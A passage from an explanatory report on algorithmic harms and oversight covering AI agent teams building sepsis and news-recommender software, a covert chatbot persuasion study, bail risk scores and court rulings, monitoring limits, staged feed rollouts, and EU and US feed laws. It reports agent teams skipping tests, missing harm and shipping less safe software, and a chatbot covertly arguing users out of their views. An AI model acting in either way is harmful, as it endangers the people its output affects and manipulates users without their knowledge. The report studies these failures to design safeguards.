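In the other task, which was closer to a news feed, the agents built software to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the articles were misinformation, and the most viewed were mostly false. The teams' software recommended more misinformation, by 3 to 17 percentage points, or about two to eight extra articles out of 50. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, so neither a model's general ability nor its record on one task reliably predicts how a team will behave on another.

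Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice the harm and to try to fix it. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. In the news task, however, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

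Each coder in the team had a narrower task than the single agent did, but the team's software was less safe. So giving each part of a system a small, well-defined job doesn't limit what the whole system can do. Courts also divide their work, and apparently nobody rechecked the score in the Mims case.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager first write down the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The experiment covered only Claude models, and its conflicting goals made some kind of failure unavoidable. A team that missed more sepsis cases also saved money, so the results are better evidence that the teams had poor priorities than that they programmed badly.

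### Chatbots that argue

A feed ranker can only choose among existing posts, but a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer a user's objections. A fault in the chatbot can also appear in many conversations at once. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested subtler persuasion. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them also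 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |

The covert effect is small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who got at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, and 51 percent of that is the overall effect of about 0.034.

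The chatbot also made a much weaker case when it mentioned basic income in passing than when it argued for it openly. It wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. More forceful arguments would probably have persuaded more people, but would also have been easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

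The ability to argue therefore greatly raises the possible effect of each contact, but it doesn't guarantee a large total effect. People seldom ask chatbots about politics now, and the total could grow if they asked more often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot can sway people. Many people have no firm view on basic income, so a chatbot might have less effect on views about abortion or immigration. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train its model to be more persuasive. The confidence interval for the 1-point vote shift runs from about 2 points in the wrong direction to nearly 4 in the intended one, so the study doesn't rule out an effect that could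 decide a close election.

### Where scope is a poor guide

A narrow tool can harm one person as much as a broad system can, because the power people give to its output can matter more than the number of things it does. The Post Office software only kept accounts, but courts treated its figures as proof of theft. One wrong answer on a COMPAS form probably helped keep Glenn Rodríguez in prison.

Broad systems can also have small measured effects, as in the trials of feeds and the covert chatbot. These trials are good evidence about the conditions they tested but weaker evidence about a breakdown, because none of the feed experiments tried to reproduce a failure like Facebook's in 2021, and the covert chatbot was much more restrained than Grok had been. Williams and Yampolskiy add that some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, helped by constant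 training, backup systems and staff with the authority to act on a problem.

Judges' errors are not independent, which also makes the comparison with human decision-makers less simple than the example of 1,000 courts suggests. In New York, for example, judges tended to overestimate the risk posed by low-risk defendants facing serious charges. Stevenson found more variety among magistrates. The one who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery, so a defendant's chances depended partly on which magistrate was on duty.

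If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation in the example is already 95. Adopting a shared score would then raise it about threefold, rather than the thirtyfold increase expected if judges' errors were independent. The court would still face a larger worst case, but it could test the score on thousands of old cases before using it, which it cannot do with a judge.

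## Setting limits, monitoring and withdrawing a system

Testing a system is of little use unless somebody has decided what a bad result would change. A court or platform must decide five things, in this order: whether to use the system at all, what it may do without a person's approval, which tests it must pass before launch, what staff will monitor afterwards, and what result will end its use. It should make the last decision before launch, because by the time a fault appears, people have budgets and reputations tied to the system. Robodebt, for example, ran for years despite legal advice that its income averaging was probably unlawful.

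### Places and groups that rejected bail scores

California's legislature voted in 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment. The bail bond industry collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law (Proposition 25). It is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of risk scores, because the law's opponents had different motives. Bond companies stood to lose their business, while Human Rights Watch distrusted the tools. The vote kept cash bail but did not ban risk scores, and most of the state's counties now use the PSA or are moving to it.

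The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk tools for years, withdrew its support in 2020 after concluding that tools built on criminal records reproduce the racial inequality in those records and that better statistics would not fix this. More than 100 civil rights and community groups had opposed the tools in 2018, though they also set conditions in their statement for places that kept using them.

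The main argument for keeping scores is that judges make predictions anyway, often badly, as Angelova and colleagues found in their study of overrides. But this supports a score only if showing it to judges improves their decisions, and the Dane County trial found no clear improvement. The argument also leaves out rules that need no prediction, such as Kentucky's automatic release of people arrested for low-level offences. A county considering a score should compare it with both such a rule and unaided judges.

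### What a score may decide alone

How far a county relies on a risk score without a judge should depend on what happens when the score is wrong. A court can correct a mistaken release more easily than a mistaken detention, so a county could reasonably release people with low scores automatically but require a judge to find reasons other than the score before detaining anyone.

The best-known American ruling on such limits concerns sentencing. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the scores described groups of offenders, not him.

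In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts behind his score and that the judge had other sufficient reasons for the sentence. But it held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any report containing the scores to carry a written warning to judges that, among other things, the formula is secret, the scores rest on group data, some studies have raised concerns about how the scores classify minority offenders, and the tool needs regular checking against changing populations.

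This protects defendants less than it seems to. Glenn Rodríguez could also check his inputs, but because the weights were secret, he struggled to show that the error he found mattered. The required warning contains no error rates, so a judge cannot tell from it whether a high-risk label is right 60 percent of the time or 11 percent. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

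### Checking a score on local cases

Before adopting a tool, a county can score people it released in past years and compare the scores with what those people did. National figures may not apply locally, because arrest and warrant practices vary between counties and the PSA's original data are at least 15 years old. A 2019 California law requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years.

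Small counties will struggle to measure a flag's accuracy for rare outcomes. Suppose a county releases 500 people a year and the violence flag marks 40 of them. If 11 percent of flagged people have a new violent arrest, that is four or five people in a typical year, but chance alone could produce anything from one to eight. Ten years of records would narrow the estimate to about 8 to 14 percent, though the oldest cases might no longer resemble current ones. Pooling recent records with those of similar counties is probably better.

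Judges need to see how well the flag works in their county. A report could print, beside each flag, how many of every 100 flagged people there had a new violent arrest, how many of every 100 unflagged people did, and which years the figures cover. A county that cannot produce these numbers has a good reason to leave the flag out of its reports.

### Overrides and corrections

New Jersey requires judges to explain in writing when they set release terms that differ from the recommendation. These explanations help a court learn why judges disagree with a score, but requiring them only for departures makes it easier to agree. A court that wants independent judgment could ask for a short reason for every detention, whatever the recommendation was.

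A court can misread a log of the cases in which judges overrode the advice. Suppose judges release 120 people whom the advice would have held, and 30 of them (25 percent) are arrested again. If the usual rate for released people with the same scores is 48 percent, the judges probably noticed something the score missed. If the judges also jail 80 people whom the advice would have released, the court cannot tell from the log whether those decisions were right, because no one can observe what the jailed people would have done if released. This is the problem of selective labels.

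When a judge overrides the tool, the mistake can be seen only if the judge released the defendant, so a court that publishes failures alone gives judges a reason to jail more people. The court should also publish the number of defendants jailed against the tool's recommendation, and use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how many of those decisions were mistakes.

Defendants also need a way to correct the facts. Under a 2019 Idaho law, either side in a criminal case can review all the data and calculations behind a defendant's bail score, and the tool's builder cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret. Because a hearing may last only minutes, lawyers need to see the answers behind the score beforehand, and staff must be able to rescore the person the same day. Prosecutors need the answers too, because an error can favour the defendant, as it did in the Mims case.

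### An assessment for a county

Suppose a county that assesses 4,000 people a year is considering the PSA. In its past records, the violence flag would have marked 900 released people, and 63 of them, or 7 percent, had a new violent arrest. The margin of error runs from about 5 to 9 percent. The county decides to show judges the other two scores in half of all cases, chosen at random, for two years. It sets these limits before the first report goes out:

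| Measure | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violence flags followed by a violent arrest | Below 50% | Leave the flag out of reports to judges |
| Reports whose advice changes when a second person rescores them, in a random 100 each month | 3 or more | Stop issuing scores until staff have rechecked all pending cases |
| Share of all defendants with a new violent arrest | Significantly higher with the scores than without | Suspend the scores and review the cases |
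| Share of all defendants released who then come to court and have no new arrest | No significant rise with the scores after two years | End the use of the scores |

The flag immediately fails the first limit. The county chose the 50 percent figure, and a much lower one could suit a flag that led only to phone calls.

If a fault changed the advice in 5 percent of reports, the monthly check would have about an 88 percent chance of reaching its limit in the first month. If only 1 percent were wrong, the check would still reach its limit about once a year, so staff would sometimes recheck cases for little benefit. The San Francisco sheriff's check of 22 assessments was much weaker, with roughly a one in three chance of including no example of a fault that affected 5 percent of assessments.

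Under the last limit, the county keeps the scores only if the trial shows that they help. With about 4,000 cases in each group, the trial would very probably detect a 4-point improvement but would have only about a 14 percent chance of detecting a 1-point improvement, so the county might drop a slightly useful tool. It could extend the trial instead, but it should decide whether to do so before seeing the results.

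### Releasing a new ranking in stages

A platform can reverse a ranking change much more easily than a court can reverse a detention, but it also makes far more changes. Nobody reviews individual feeds, so the practical limits are on who may approve a change, how many people get it first, and what result would lead the platform to cancel it.

In a staged release, a small random group of users gets the new weights while a similar group keeps the old ones. If the change looks safe when the two groups are compared, engineers extend it to more people. They can also keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old ranking for months after everyone else has switched. This can reveal effects that build up slowly, such as changes in which accounts people follow.

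A holdout would probably not have caught Facebook's failed demotions in 2021. If both groups' posts passed through the same broken software, views of misinformation would have risen in both, with no difference between them. Engineers need a second alarm based on totals, such as all views of posts that fact-checkers have judged false. They could also run a test post with a known demotion through the system every hour and check that its score falls by the right amount.

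Holdouts also miss part of the effect of authors adapting to a new ranking. If the ranking rewards insults, people will write more of them, and users in the holdout will see those posts too. Comparing the holdout with its own earlier months would help, although news events also change what people post.

Engineers may be able to restore a news feed's old ranking weights in minutes, but the feed will still differ from the old one. The platform may have already trained its model on responses to the new ranking, and users will still follow the accounts they found through it. Engineers should therefore save the old model along with the old weights, and roll back early.

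### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also treats some tools that help law enforcement assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. A bail score in a European court would probably qualify under one of these categories. Its makers would then have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it.

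These duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the 16-month delay leaves the duties unchanged. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the delay only gives the EU more time.

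Since February 2025, the EU has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity, so it would probably allow a judge to consider a score based on past convictions.

The AI Act does not govern American courts. In Europe, it may not cover the simplest risk scores, because it excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A court could argue that a nine-factor points table is software of this kind, although a regression originally set the points. The Act's high-risk list also leaves out feed rankers.

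A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), covers feeds. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their recommenders every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also take effective steps to reduce the risks, pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and offer at least one feed that does not use profiling.

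#### Enforcement against feeds

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's feed repeatedly recommending similar videos, including ones about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok disputes this, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's risk report and found that its evidence did not address the problem of harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok uses software to break up these runs, but it does not disclose how much repetition it allows. It based its risk rating partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The videos in a harmful run may not break any rules, so the number of removals does not show whether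 a teenager is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also counted how many people used its safety tools, which does not show that the tools worked.

The Commission had already objected to TikTok's infinite scroll in February (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Its July findings against Facebook and Instagram also covered personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). All of these findings are preliminary. In a 3 December finding about scam advertisements, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission explains that the company can read the file and reply, and that if the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

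The Commission has issued large fines under the DSA over other matters. It fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and illegal goods, as Chávarri (2026) reports in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It accepted X's proposed remedies in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but X is still challenging the fine. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

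The risk duties do not apply to smaller platforms. These duties also set no maximum weight for a reply and no limit on similar videos in a row, so a platform has to choose its own limits and defend them. The feed without profiling helps only people who switch to it.

### State laws on feeds for minors

California and New York regulate feeds more directly. California's SB 976 bars feeds personalised using a minor's past behaviour unless a parent consents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). A newer California law, AB 1709, removes personalised feeds and autoplay for everyone under 16, according to Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that supported it. New York's rules under the SAFE for Kids Act limit minors to posts from accounts they follow or select, in a set order such as newest first. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms*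 (2026) compares the consent rules, and Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, gives the California dates.

| Law | Users it covers | Can a parent lift the limit on feeds? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under 18 | Yes | Age checks from 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | No | 1 January 2027 |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18, or age not confirmed | Yes | 25 January 2027 |

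A court could still strike down the California law, SB 976. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show a teenager is protected speech. On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law, writing that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. The case is now before a federal appeals court. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues that the law also violates the rights of teenagers, who use recommendations to find other people's speech.

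The mirror comparison does not describe a ranker very well. On X, the main feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' values, so it reflected what people respond to more than what they care about. This does not necessarily weaken the ruling, since a formula that predicts responses may not express a view.

These laws do not change adults' feeds, but adults will have to confirm their age to keep them. New York requires large platforms to use outside age-checking systems, which may accept government identification but cannot require it (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). A newest-first feed also does not remove harmful posts from accounts a teenager already follows, and in the 2020 election study it contained more untrustworthy material than the ranked feed.

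AB 1709 may at least produce useful evidence. Californians just under and just over 16 are similar, but only the older ones can have a personalised feed, so researchers could compare the two groups. Some children will lie about their age, however. And because 16-year-olds still need a parent's consent under SB 976, the effect would be visible mainly among families who consent.

### An assessment for a platform

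Suppose a video platform with 40 million daily users wants to give more weight to predicted viewing time. This could lead to longer runs of videos on one theme, so the platform measures the share of users who see five or more videos about extreme dieting or self-harm in a day. The share is 2 percent under the current weights, and the platform sets a limit of 2.1 percent because each extra 0.1 percentage points means 40,000 more people a day.

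It gives the new weights to 1 percent of users, or 400,000 people, and compares them with another 400,000 on the old weights. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.06 percentage points either way. The platform agrees on its response to each kind of result in advance:

| Measured rise | 95% confidence interval | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points | −0.03 to 0.09 | Extend the new weights to 10% of users |
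| 0.05 points | −0.01 to 0.11 | Stay at 1% and collect more data |
| 0.12 points | 0.06 to 0.18 | Restore the old weights |

In the middle case, the interval includes rises above the limit, so the platform has not yet shown that the change is safe enough. A company in a hurry might launch anyway, because an ordinary significance test would detect no harm.

After a full launch, the platform keeps 1 percent of users on the old weights for a year. If the share among all users passes 2.3 percent on any day, an alarm goes off and the software restores the old weights. Engineers then look for the cause. A news story about a celebrity's eating disorder could set off the alarm when nothing is wrong with the ranker, but users would just get the previous ranking for a few days.

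These comparisons would miss much rarer harms. If the rate of serious injuries linked to a dangerous challenge rose from 1 to 1.5 per 100,000 users, detecting the change would take nearly 8 million people in each group, about twice as many as the 10 percent stage provides. The platform therefore needs a named employee who reads the most serious user reports and can order a rollback without waiting for a statistically significant result.
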